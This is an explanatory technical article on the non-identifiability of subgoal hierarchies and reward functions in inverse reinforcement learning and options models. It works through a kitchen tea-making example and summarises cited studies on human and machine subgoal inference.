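# Why demonstrations do not determine a unique hierarchy of subgoals

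## What does it mean to explain behaviour by subgoals, and when is the explanation unique?

A hierarchy of subgoals describes behaviour by dividing a long task into intermediate aims, and may divide those aims into smaller ones. Roboticists, machine-learning researchers and cognitive scientists try to infer such hierarchies from recordings of people at work. A robot that has learned the steps of one task can reuse them in another, and an assistant who knows which step a colleague has reached can help with the next. However, the observer sees only the actions and has to infer the aims from them. Often several hierarchies explain the same actions equally well. The question of identifiability is whether further recordings would eliminate all but one of them.

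### Subgoals, options and levels

Suppose Ana makes a cup of tea every morning while a camera records her. The standard model of this situation is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. Each state is a full description of the scene, such as where Ana stands, whether the kettle is full and whether the water is hot. Actions include stepping to the sink and opening the tap. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. Ana's policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

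The recording is a demonstration, which is a sequence of states and actions without rewards. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring a reward function from behaviour. Inferring subgoals is a related problem in which the observer looks for a structure of intermediate aims, either instead of a reward function or in addition to one.

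A subgoal is a state, or a set of states, that Ana is supposedly trying to reach on the way to finishing the task, such as a full kettle, boiling water or a tea bag in the mug. Researchers commonly use options to predict actions from subgoals. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes options as an extension of ordinary actions. An option has a rule for where it may start, a policy for choosing actions, and a rule for when it stops. "Fill the kettle" may start wherever the empty kettle is within reach. Its policy is to take the kettle to the tap and run the water, and it stops when the kettle is full. A high-level policy then chooses the next option. A boundary is the time step at which one option stops and Ana chooses again. She may choose the same option, so a boundary need not coincide with a visible change in what she is doing.

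Options can also contain other options. "Boil the water" might consist of "fill the kettle" and "heat the kettle", and "fill the kettle" might consist of smaller movements. Each layer is a nesting level, and an explanation with a single level is flat. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a journey to New York. Part of the journey is walking out of the house, which involves standing up, grabbing the luggage and walking to the door. The definition of an option sets no minimum size, so even a single action counts as an option that stops after one step.

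The camera records none of this structure. Options, boundaries and levels are all things that the observer adds to the states and actions in order to account for them. (Some researchers add a reward machine instead, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task and pays reward by stage.)

### Three ways of fitting equally well

The likelihood of an explanation is the probability that it assigns to the observed actions. To compute it for a sequence of subgoals, *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) cuts the recorded path at the moments when it reaches each subgoal. The paper assumes that within each piece the person heads for the current subgoal efficiently but with some noise. This gives a probability for every step, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities.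 If the path misses a subgoal or reaches the subgoals in the wrong order, the likelihood is zero.

Two explanations can fit "equally well" in three different senses, and arguments about subgoals go wrong when they switch between them. Suppose Ana begins the recorded morning by walking to the kettle. The four explanations below differ only in their account of how she chooses her first move.

| Explanation | Kettle first | Mug first | Tea tin first |
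|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between kettle and mug | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss between kettle and tin | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Kettle only rarely | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Coin toss between two options, "see to the water" and "see to the mug" | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All four explanations permit the recording, which is the weakest sense of fit, because each gives a kettle-first morning some chance of happening. Three of them also give the recording the same likelihood, while "kettle only rarely" gives it a lower one. But a tie in likelihood on finite data can be accidental. After ten kettle-first mornings, the two plain coin tosses are still tied at one chance in 1,024 each, but a single mug-first morning would reduce the likelihood of the kettle-or-tin explanation to zero. No number of recorded mornings can distinguish the kettle-or-mug toss from the toss between two options, because they give the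 same distribution over everything Ana might do in that kitchen.

Only this last relation is observational equivalence. Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) defines it for models of repeated choice. Two sets of hidden parameters are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability for every choice in every observable state. All the explanations equivalent to a given one make up its equivalence class. The paper calls a model identified if no two different sets of parameters are equivalent, so that every class has just one member.

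Evidence suggests that people inferring subgoals go well beyond checking which subgoals permit a path, and also consider how likely those subgoals make it. Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 adults sets of eight paths through a simulated warehouse and asked which lists of items the workers were collecting. A model that counted how many paths passed through a given set of items had a correlation of 0.27 with the answers. Using likelihoods, one path at a time, raised the correlation to 0.64, and letting several paths share a list raised it to 0.97. Because these correlations measure agreement with human judges, they don't show how much an ideal observer could recover.

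No hierarchical explanation is strictly unique, because we can always rename its parts. For example, four options have 24 possible numberings, and no recording could favour one over another. Such relabellings don't matter, so it is more useful to call an explanation "identifiable" when unlimited data of the given kind determine it up to differences that the observer has declared harmless in advance.

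Reward functions can also differ without changing behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in every environment with the same states. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, gives an equivalent reward function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats a person whose unknown reward is added to a known reward for each task. Rescaling only the unknown reward can then change behaviour, so only adding a constant is sure to leave behaviour unchanged.

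Whether an ambiguity is harmless also depends on how the explanation will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this exact by comparing two partitions of the set of all reward functions. The first groups rewards that would generate the same data, and the second groups rewards that would give the same answer in the intended application. The data suffice if every group in the first partition lies inside a group in the second. By that standard, one long option "make tea" and a chain of three shorter options are more than relabellings of each other, even if they predict the same behaviour on uninterrupted mornings, because they may differ on what Ana would do after an interruption.

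### The ambiguity that exists before any hierarchy

Part of the ambiguity already exists in flat inverse reinforcement learning, which has no subgoals, even under generous assumptions. Suppose the observer has unlimited data and knows the dynamics, the discount factor and how Ana plans, so that only her reward function is unknown. Ana follows the entropy-regularised optimal policy, which maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is then proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action (its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows) and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If she can go first to the kettle, with a value of 2, or to the mug, with a value of 1, and $\lambda$ is 1, she starts with the kettle on about 73% of mornings.

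Now choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. This function is a potential, and with discount factor $\gamma$ it defines a new, "shaped" reward, here in the form that Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over where the action may lead. The policy stays the same because the change raises the long-run value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between the actions available in that state. Add 5 to both of Ana's values and she still starts with the kettle on 73% of mornings.

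For example, suppose that every action gives Ana a reward of −1, a finished cup of tea gives 20, and the discount factor is 0.9. Set $\Phi$ to −10 in the one state where she stands at the sink with the empty kettle, and to 0 everywhere else. The step that brings her to the sink now has a reward of 8 instead of −1, and her next action, opening the tap, has a reward of −11. The 9 added on arrival exactly offsets the 10 subtracted one step later, which is discounted to 9. An observer who saw the shaped reward would find a bonus for reaching the sink and might well take the sink for a subgoal. The same method can add a bonus or, with the opposite sign, a penalty at any state without changing Ana's behaviour.

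In this setting, potentials also account for all the ambiguity, since two rewards on states and actions lead to the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by a potential term. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar and to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021). Magnac and Thesmar, both economists, proved their version for a two-period model in which choices vary because of random shocks to taste rather than a bonus for randomness. They showed that the data determine the payoff of every alternative once we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and present and future preferences for one reference alternative. If any of these changes, other payoffs can fit the same data. Cao and colleagues showed that for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ on states, exactly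 one reward function makes that policy optimal with $v$ as the long-run value of each state.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in a state sum to one, so $n$ numbers remain free. In a kitchen with 1,000 states and five actions, perfect knowledge of Ana's policy fixes 4,000 of the 5,000 numbers and leaves 1,000 free. One admissible choice sets $v$ to zero everywhere. The reward for each action is then $\lambda$ times the logarithm of its probability, and Ana appears to give no thought to the future. If the discount factor is also unknown, the observer cannot tell whether she considers the future at all. Magnac and Thesmar note an earlier proof that any model of a forward-looking chooser is observationally equivalent to a static one.

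*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states to general state and action spaces, where rewards may also change on events to which the policy gives probability zero. Skalse and colleagues find a similar freedom when the observer has trajectories from a fixed starting point instead of the policy itself, because the data do not constrain the rewards of transitions that Ana could never reach. The ambiguity is greater if her choices are not random. If she always takes a best action, a reward of zero everywhere explains whatever she does, and so does a reward of 1 for each action the camera recorded and 0 for the rest.

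### Why it matters when the task or the surroundings change

An observer who only wants to reproduce Ana's behaviour in the same kitchen can use any reward in the class, because they all yield the same policy there. But they may yield different policies elsewhere. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of policy forecasts. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a forecaster needs the rewards people actually face, not just rewards that fit their past behaviour.

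The prize at the sink can make a forecast fail. If an open dishwasher now blocks the direct way to the sink, a step in that direction leaves Ana where she was. Under her original reward, the step brings a penalty of 1 and no gain, so she walks round the table. Under the shaped reward, each attempt still adds 8, and she never incurs the balancing penalty of 11 because she never reaches the sink. Repeating the attempt for ever has a discounted value of 80, compared with at most 20 for tea. Although the two rewards predicted the same behaviour on every morning the camera recorded, the shaped reward now predicts that Ana will keep walking into the dishwasher instead of taking the short detour.

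If the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, the potential terms adjust to the new layout, but the reward remains ambiguous in another way. The observer learns only the average reward of an action over its usual outcomes, and can shift reward among those outcomes or assign any reward to outcomes that never occurred. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics have changed, the action can be given any expected value by some reward consistent with the old behaviour. Changing only the discount factor can cause a similar problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that rewards that are indistinguishable under one discount factor can have different optimal policies under another.

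Explanations with and without a subgoal can likewise fit the same behaviour but predict different behaviour elsewhere. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 23 people animated figures walking through a simple maze to a marked goal. In one condition a wall stood in the way and the figure took the direct route around it. The figure might have wanted only to reach the goal, or it might have wanted to visit the square at the top of the wall first. From a different starting point, the first explanation predicts a path straight to the goal and the second predicts a detour through the square. The experimenters asked the viewers which path they expected. Viewers did not expect the detour after seeing direct walks, but they did after seeing walks that went out of their way to pass through the square, and more firmly with each further example. A model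 that allowed for subgoals had a correlation of 0.96 with these judgments, and a model with only a final goal had one of −0.03. Because the experimenters had drawn the paths, the figures had no real aims against which to check the viewers' guesses.

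## Why do many different subgoal sequences fit the same actions?

Anyone who walks directly to a destination passes other places on the way, and each of them could also have been a subgoal. In the maze experiment, the figure that took the direct route round the wall would have crossed the square at the top whether or not that square was a subgoal. A short proof shows that the same ambiguity arises for every state on a shortest route.

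### Heading for a waypoint on the way

Let $d(s,t)$ be the smallest number of moves that takes Ana from state $s$ to state $t$. Suppose that a waypoint $w$ lies on a shortest route from $s$ to her goal $g$, so that $d(s,g)=d(s,w)+d(w,g)$. If Ana heads for $w$ first, an efficient move takes her to a state $s'$ that is one move closer to $w$. From there she can go to $w$ and then on to $g$, so

$$d(s',g)\le d(s',w)+d(w,g)=d(s,w)-1+d(w,g)=d(s,g)-1$$

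The move has also brought her one step closer to $g$, so every efficient move towards $w$ is also an efficient move towards $g$. Conversely, if Ana takes a shortest route to $g$ through $w$, the first part of her walk must be a shortest route to $w$, because any shortcut to $w$ would shorten the whole walk. A person heading for $w$ first could therefore have taken the actions recorded for Ana.

The same argument applies to each part of the walk, so any selection of the states Ana visited, in the order she visited them, can serve as her subgoals. A shortest route of 20 moves has 19 states between its start and end, which gives 524,288 possible lists of subgoals.

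If Ana picks at random among the efficient moves, adding a visited state $w$ to her list can also raise the likelihood of the recorded walk, and never lowers it. Every efficient move towards $w$ also leads towards $g$, but some efficient moves towards $g$ may lead away from $w$. Adding $w$ thus leaves her with the same number of moves to pick from or fewer, so each move she made is at least as likely as before. The list of every visited state therefore has the highest likelihood, although other lists may share it.

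### A walk across five tiles

Suppose the kitchen floor is a grid of 5 by 5 tiles. We label each tile by its column and row, starting from 0, and Ana can move one tile left, right, up or down. She walks from (0,0) to (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) and (2,2), turning at (2,0). We assume her final goal is (2,2) and that she always chooses uniformly at random among the moves that shorten the distance to her current subgoal. Each of the three tiles in between may or may not have been a subgoal, so there are eight possible lists of subgoals.

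| Subgoals before (2,2) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 and 4 | Likelihood of one walk | Likelihood of ten identical walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/1,048,576 |
| (2,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/1,048,576 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| (1,0), (2,1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| (2,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0), (2,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,0), (2,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
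| (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no subgoal, Ana could go right or up from each of the first two tiles, so each choice she made there has a probability of 1/2. From the corner she can only go up. If the corner is one of her subgoals, every step has a probability of 1, whatever her other subgoals are.

Suppose an observer starts by giving all eight lists the same probability. One walk raises the probability that the corner is a subgoal from 50% to 73%, and ten identical walks raise it to 99.95%. The probability that (2,1) is a subgoal stays at exactly 50%, because adding it to a list never changes the likelihood of the walks. The probability that (1,0) is a subgoal rises to 55% after one walk and then falls back towards 50%. The early rise comes only from the lists without the corner, and further walks make those lists less plausible.

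For walks from (0,0) to (2,2), the four lists containing the corner all assign probability 1 to this route and 0 to every other route. This makes them observationally equivalent, so more recordings of the same task can't distinguish them, though recordings with a different start or end might.

The ambiguity grows if the camera may have stopped before Ana did. Every step she took brought her closer to all nine tiles in columns 2 to 4 and rows 2 to 4, so she could have been heading directly for any of them. The likelihood of her recorded steps is 1/4 for each of the three goals in column 2 and 1/16 for each of the other six. If (2,2) may be an intermediate subgoal, her final goal could be any of the 25 tiles. With subgoals at (2,0) and (2,2), all four recorded steps have probability 1 wherever she goes next.

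Even the strong evidence for the corner depends on assumptions about the floor and Ana's choices. If a table covers (0,1) and (1,1), she has to go through the corner, and the likelihood is 1 without any subgoal. It is also 1 if she just likes to go right first and turn later. An observer can check for a table, but other constraints, such as a need to keep a cup level, may be harder to see. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2020) accounts for such constraints by giving each part of a demonstration both a goal and constraints that apply only during that part, such as keeping an axis aligned. In such a model, a turn may be due to a constraint rather than a goal.

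### Detours and coincidences

A detour is better evidence of a subgoal. Suppose Ana walks along the bottom row to (3,0), goes up to (3,2) and then steps left to (2,2), taking six moves instead of four. Her step from (2,0) to (3,0) leads away from (2,2), so under the same assumptions she must have had a subgoal in column 3. But it could have been any of the three tiles she visited there, and she may have had other subgoals too. The likelihood of her path is 1/4 if her only subgoal was (3,0), 1/16 if it was (3,1) and 1/8 if it was (3,2). It is 1 if her subgoals were (3,0) and then (3,2).

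People also treat detours as evidence. In the warehouse study by Nakahashi and colleagues, workers had lists of items to deliver but could also pick up extra items if this added no steps, so collecting an item didn't prove that it was on the list. In some of the study's 22 jobs, workers could collect everything on their lists without leaving a shortest route, and the researchers note that these paths gave no direct evidence for any subgoal. In others, workers had to make detours. In one job, every path included a detour to collect item 5, and every path also included other items. Observers most often inferred that only item 5 was on the list.

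Observers could also identify subgoals without detours. In another job, where all the paths were efficient, they correctly inferred two lists, one with only item 1 and one with only item 3. Nakahashi and colleagues explain this by how likely a worker was to pass those items by coincidence. The same reasoning applies to Ana's corner. Without a subgoal, she would pass through it on a quarter of her walks, so the chance of her doing so eight times in a row would be 1 in 65,536.

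For any path, the list with the highest likelihood is the longest one the path allows. A model that always chose that list had a correlation of only 0.50 with observers' answers, so observers were not simply choosing by likelihood. The model that matched them best let several paths share a list and had a strong prior preference for sharing. Before considering the route, it gave each of the eight paths only about a 0.2% chance of needing a new list. Its advantage over the model that treated each path separately therefore came from an assumption about how often workers reuse their lists, not from a better account of their individual steps.

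### What priors decide in Bayesian subgoal models

When several explanations have the same likelihood, an observer needs some other reason to choose between them. Bayesian models represent that reason as a prior probability for each explanation. They multiply the prior by the likelihood and rank the explanations by the result, which is proportional to the posterior probability. If two explanations have the same likelihood, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors, and further demonstrations that both predict equally well leave this ratio unchanged.

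*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) introduced a model that infers subgoals without fixing their number in advance. It sorts the recorded actions into groups, each with one subgoal. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*(s,a,g))$, where $Q^*$ is the long-run value of the action for someone rewarded only at subgoal $g$, and $\alpha$ represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill.

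The prior over groups is a Chinese restaurant process. Each new action joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant $\eta$. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the first nine actions form groups of six and three. The tenth action joins the larger group with probability 6/10, joins the smaller with probability 3/10 and starts a new one with probability 1/10. The prior therefore favours a few large groups.

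Another prior concerns where the subgoals are. To save computation, Michini and How consider only states that the demonstrator visited. Excluding goals that the demonstrator never reached can change the decomposition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two paths that approach the same goal but stop before reaching it. A model restricted to visited states needs a separate subgoal for each path, whereas an unrestricted model can explain both with one goal further on.

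Michini and How tested their method on a 20 by 20 grid with three subgoals. The demonstrator went to row 12, then row 17, then back to row 2, so a single destination explained the actions poorly. After 100 rounds of sampling, the most probable subgoal locations were correct, but the assignment of subgoals to actions had not settled where the subgoal was "somewhat ambiguous". They also prove that, if the model's assumptions hold, enough sampling will find the most probable explanation. But if several explanations are equally probable, more sampling cannot show which one is true.

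The paper suggests that inferred subgoals can help an analyst to separate important states from transitory ones. For Ana's walk, the result depends heavily on the prior over groups. Let $\eta$ be 1, give each of the five visited tiles the same prior chance of being a subgoal, and keep the rule that she chooses uniformly among the shortening moves. We can place all four steps in one group heading for (2,2), or place the first two in a group heading for the corner and the last two in a group heading for (2,2). Multiplying the prior for the grouping, the prior for the subgoals and the likelihood gives

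$$\frac14\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac14=\frac1{80}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{24}\cdot\frac1{25}\cdot1=\frac1{600}$$

The single group is 7.5 times as probable, although its likelihood is four times lower. After a second identical walk, it is about 44 times as probable. Repetition therefore makes the corner less convincing here, although it made the corner more convincing in the earlier calculation.

This is because, under the Chinese restaurant process, the probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups. It doesn't depend on where Ana is or which subgoal she was just pursuing, so a switch at the corner on every walk counts as a series of coincidences. Šošić and colleagues identify this as the method's central limitation. In their model, each action or state is more likely to share a subgoal with others nearby. In one version, nearness is in space, and every state has a fixed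 subgoal. In another, it is in time, so Ana may pursue different subgoals on different visits to the same tile. The observer has to decide which version fits the demonstrator, and this affects which groupings are possible.

Šošić and colleagues also object to the formula for action probabilities. The long-run value of a subgoal's reward depends on how soon and how often the demonstrator would receive it. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping towards a subgoal rather than away from it changes the value more than twice as much when the subgoal is two steps away as when it is ten. Under the formula, efficient steps therefore count as stronger evidence for the nearer subgoal. They found that the formula favours the ends of recorded paths as subgoals, along with corners and borders, where walls tend to keep the agent in place. They rescale the values in each state so that the best action scores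 1 and the worst scores 0. In an example with walls, the rescaled model gave high probability to every state in three corridors, because a subgoal anywhere in them explained the demonstration equally well.

Predicting actions well does not show which subgoals are real, or whether there are any. Michini and How's method performed about as well as established methods on demonstrations generated from a single reward function, with no sequence of subgoals. Šošić and colleagues report that their model outperformed the alternatives even when rewards were spread over many states and its assumption of subgoals was false.

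A more recent experiment shows how a subgoal model can explain individual actions while missing the steps researchers had in mind. In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) simulated a robot arm that approached a box, pushed it off a table, continued to a turning point and then moved back towards the table. They compared five ways of dividing the demonstration into these four phases, including BN-IRL, which is Michini and How's approach, and their own method, BNG-IRL, which combines subgoals with features such as contact force and the distance to the box.

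| Method | What it uses | Time steps labelled correctly (%) | Edit score | F1 at 10%, 25% and 50% overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNG-IRL | Subgoals and features | 89.3 | 66.7 | 80.0, 80.0, 80.0 | 79.2 |
| BNGMM | Clusters of features | 79.5 | 57.1 | 100, 75.0, 75.0 | 77.3 |
| BOCPD | Sudden changes in force | 77.0 | 80.0 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 71.4 |
| AWE | Straight lines between waypoints | 73.0 | 50.0 | 75.0, 75.0, 75.0 | 69.6 |
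| BN-IRL | Subgoals only | 41.8 | 4.7 | 85.7, 57.1, 0.0 | 37.9 |

The edit score measures whether a method finds the right segments in the right order. The F1 scores measure how many segments it finds correctly, with increasingly strict requirements for overlap.

BN-IRL came last because it assigned most observations to a single subgoal, the last state of the demonstration. Willibald and Lee explain that the method judges each action on its own. Many of the arm's movements before the turning point were reasonable first steps towards where it eventually stopped. Only the later movements, which overshot that place and came back, show that the arm was not heading directly there.

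Their remedy is to judge an action together with the path that followed it. They divide the value of following the demonstrated path to a possible subgoal by the value of the best route there. Since the only reward comes on arrival, this ratio is the discount factor raised to the number of extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a path that is four steps too long scores about 0.66, while a shortest route scores 1. This makes the final state a poor explanation for movements before the turning point. But on Ana's first step across the tiles, each of the four tiles ahead of her scores 1. The remedy works only when there is a detour, and on a shortest route it removes even the evidence for the corner.

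The table also suggests that features other than movement accounted for much of the methods' performance. BNGMM missed the turning point and doesn't infer subgoals at all, yet its average was within two points of the best. The experiment used one simulated demonstration of one task. The scores measure agreement with four phases the researchers defined, so BN-IRL's low score doesn't mean that it explained the arm's individual actions badly.

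### Waypoints that every demonstration shares

Another approach is to collect varied demonstrations and treat whatever they have in common as the subgoals. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg et al., 2016), an early example, looks for places where the pattern of motion changes in the same way across demonstrations. This method would pick out Ana's corner whether the corner was her subgoal or a table forced her to turn there. It would also miss a subgoal that she passed without changing direction.

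*Learning Problem Decomposition for Efficient Sequential Multi-object Manipulation Planning* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general rule in a method called Learn2Decompose. The method describes each scene by a set of facts, such as "block B is clear" or "the tomato is cooked". An algorithm searches 40 successful demonstrations for sequences of facts that occur in the same order in at least 90% of them. It discards any sequence contained in a longer one and treats the rest as subgoals. Starting the demonstrations from different arrangements removes many accidental similarities. But if the observer had only repeated recordings of Ana's walk, the rule would return every tile on her route, including the two that the likelihood leaves undecided.

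The rule finds states that successful demonstrations regularly pass through, but the demonstrations may pass through them for different reasons. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a block must physically be clear before the robot can put another block on top of it. In their cooking task, the user requires the robot to wash and cut an ingredient before cooking it, although the robot could physically cook it unwashed and whole. Both kinds of state appear in the same order in every demonstration, so the rule returns both as subgoals.

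An unavoidable waypoint can satisfy the 90% rule even if nobody intended to visit it. Suppose the only way for Ana to reach the kettle is through a door. From any position on her side of the door, the distance to the kettle is the distance to the door plus a fixed number of steps, so a move brings her closer to the kettle exactly when it brings her closer to the door. The explanations with and without the door as a subgoal therefore give every move the same probability, wherever she starts on that side. She could have avoided the corner, so her repeated visits there were evidence that she meant to go there. But the 90% rule would treat the door and the corner alike, because both would appear in all the demonstrations.

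The rule can also miss real subgoals. If Ana fetches milk on half of her mornings, fetching it is a subgoal on those mornings but falls well below the threshold. The warehouse workers who alternated between item lists would cause the same problem.

These errors matter less for Zhang and colleagues, who want a robot to replan quickly when someone disturbs the scene. A state that every successful plan must pass through is a useful checkpoint whether or not anyone values it. In a task with eight blocks, their full method took an average of 2.4 seconds to replan after the blocks' positions changed, while the standard planner found no plan within three minutes. The 40 demonstrations also came from a planning program, so there were no human intentions to recover.

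The difference between an unavoidable state and an intended one matters when another route is available. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a state that every route to the goal must visit. People may want to visit some bottlenecks but never mention them because they expect to pass through them anyway. For example, a tourist who asks the way to an art museum may expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre. A guide who knows about the metro could get the tourist there without doing either.

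The method treats the tourist's unstated subgoals as an unknown subset of the bottlenecks on the routes the tourist might have in mind. Two bottlenecks give four possible subsets, and ten give 1,024. If one route can include all the bottlenecks, it will satisfy the tourist whichever of them mattered, so the guide needs to ask only when no such route exists.

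## Why do the data not fix where one option ends and the next begins?

A list of subgoals also fixes the boundaries, because each aim ends when Ana reaches its subgoal. But an option can stop at random, stop in many different states, or stop and immediately restart, and its policy need not take an efficient route to any particular state. This makes the boundaries harder to locate, even with unlimited recordings.

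Suppose Ana is now stirring her tea. Each turn of the spoon is either clockwise or anticlockwise and leaves the state unchanged. In a long recording, she repeats her last direction 80% of the time and reverses it 20%. An observer explains this with two options, "stir clockwise" and "stir anticlockwise", each of which always turns the spoon in its own direction. Every reversal must then be a boundary. But there may also be boundaries between two turns in the same direction, where Ana ended an option and then chose it again.

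### The probability of a demonstration

Options usually follow the "call and return" rule, which *OneDemo* (2026) describes as standard. Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017) describe it as a series of random draws in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*. The high-level policy picks the first option. At each later step, the current option $o$ stops with probability $b_o(s)$, where $s$ is the current state. If it stops, the high-level policy picks option $o'$ with probability $h(o'\mid s)$; otherwise $o$ continues. Ana then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_o(a\mid s)$, where $o$ is the option now running, and the scene moves to its next state.

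The camera records the states $s_0,\dots,s_{T-1}$ and actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$, but not the options $o_t$ or the stopping events $e_t$, which equal 1 at a boundary and 0 otherwise. To get the probability of the recording, we add up the probabilities of all the hidden histories that could have produced it:

$$\sum_{o_0,\dots,o_{T-1}}\ \sum_{e_1,\dots,e_{T-1}} p(s_0)\,h(o_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}c_t\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_{o_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\ \prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

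The first two factors are the probabilities of the starting state and the first option. The factor $c_t$ is the probability of what happens to the option at step $t$. It is $b_{o_{t-1}}(s_t)\,h(o_t\mid s_t)$ if the old option stops, and $1-b_{o_{t-1}}(s_t)$ if it continues, in which case $o_t$ must equal $o_{t-1}$. The last two products are the probabilities of Ana's actions and of the resulting changes in the scene. The changes in the scene have the same probability under every explanation, so they don't affect comparisons between explanations.

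For example, suppose each stirring option stops with probability 0.4 after each turn, and Ana then chooses between the two options with equal probability. If her first turn is clockwise, she can make a second clockwise turn by continuing the same option (0.6) or by stopping and choosing clockwise again (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). To make the third turn anticlockwise, she has to stop and choose the other option (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Adding the two histories, the probability that her next two turns are clockwise and then anticlockwise is (0.6 + 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.16.

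This sum has the form of a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random with probabilities that depend only on its current value. Each hidden state has its own distribution over observations. Here the option is the hidden state and the action is the observation. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021) treat the options model as a special case of a hidden Markov model in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*. The options model is more complicated because its probabilities also depend on the scene, which Ana's actions alter.

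The likeness makes the sum manageable. Twenty steps with two options allow about a million sequences of options, not counting the stopping events. But an observer can work through the recording while storing, for each option, only the joint probability of the actions so far and of Ana now being in that option. Each new step requires four updates, one for each pair of old and new options. The Baum-Welch algorithm uses the same method to fit hidden Markov models by expectation-maximisation. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) proves that a version of this algorithm works for options under certain conditions, but identifiability is one of its assumptions.

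### Stopping and choosing combine into one probability

Each stopping event appears in only one factor of the sum, so we can add its two cases together at each step. The result is the switching probability, the chance that option $o'$ is running after this step's stopping and choosing if option $o$ was running before:

$$K(o'\mid o,s)=\big(1-b_o(s)\big)\,[o'=o]+b_o(s)\,h(o'\mid s)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two options are the same and 0 otherwise. Once we replace the stopping events by $K$, the probability of a recording depends on the stopping probabilities only through $K$, and on $h$ only through $K$ and the choice of the first option. Two explanations with the same option policies, first choices and switching probabilities therefore give every recording the same probability.

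Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, reach the same formula by treating the previous option as part of the state and the next option as an action. They prove that every sequence of states and options has the same probability under both descriptions. So even if the camera could record which option Ana was following at every step, the recording would not show where one option ends and the next begins.

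The stirring example shows how much this leaves open. In the "even" explanation below, both options are equally likely to stop. In the "uneven" one, Ana seldom stops the clockwise option but nearly always stops the anticlockwise option after a turn, and then usually chooses it again.

| | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at a boundary (clockwise, anticlockwise) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Chance of stopping (clockwise, anticlockwise) | 0.4, 0.4 | 4/15, 0.8 |
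| Switch from clockwise to anticlockwise | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 4/15 × 0.75 = 0.2 |
| Switch from anticlockwise to clockwise | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |
| Average number of boundaries in 1,000 turns | 400 | 533 |
| Chance of a boundary between two clockwise turns | 25% | 8% |
| Chance of a boundary between two anticlockwise turns | 25% | 75% |

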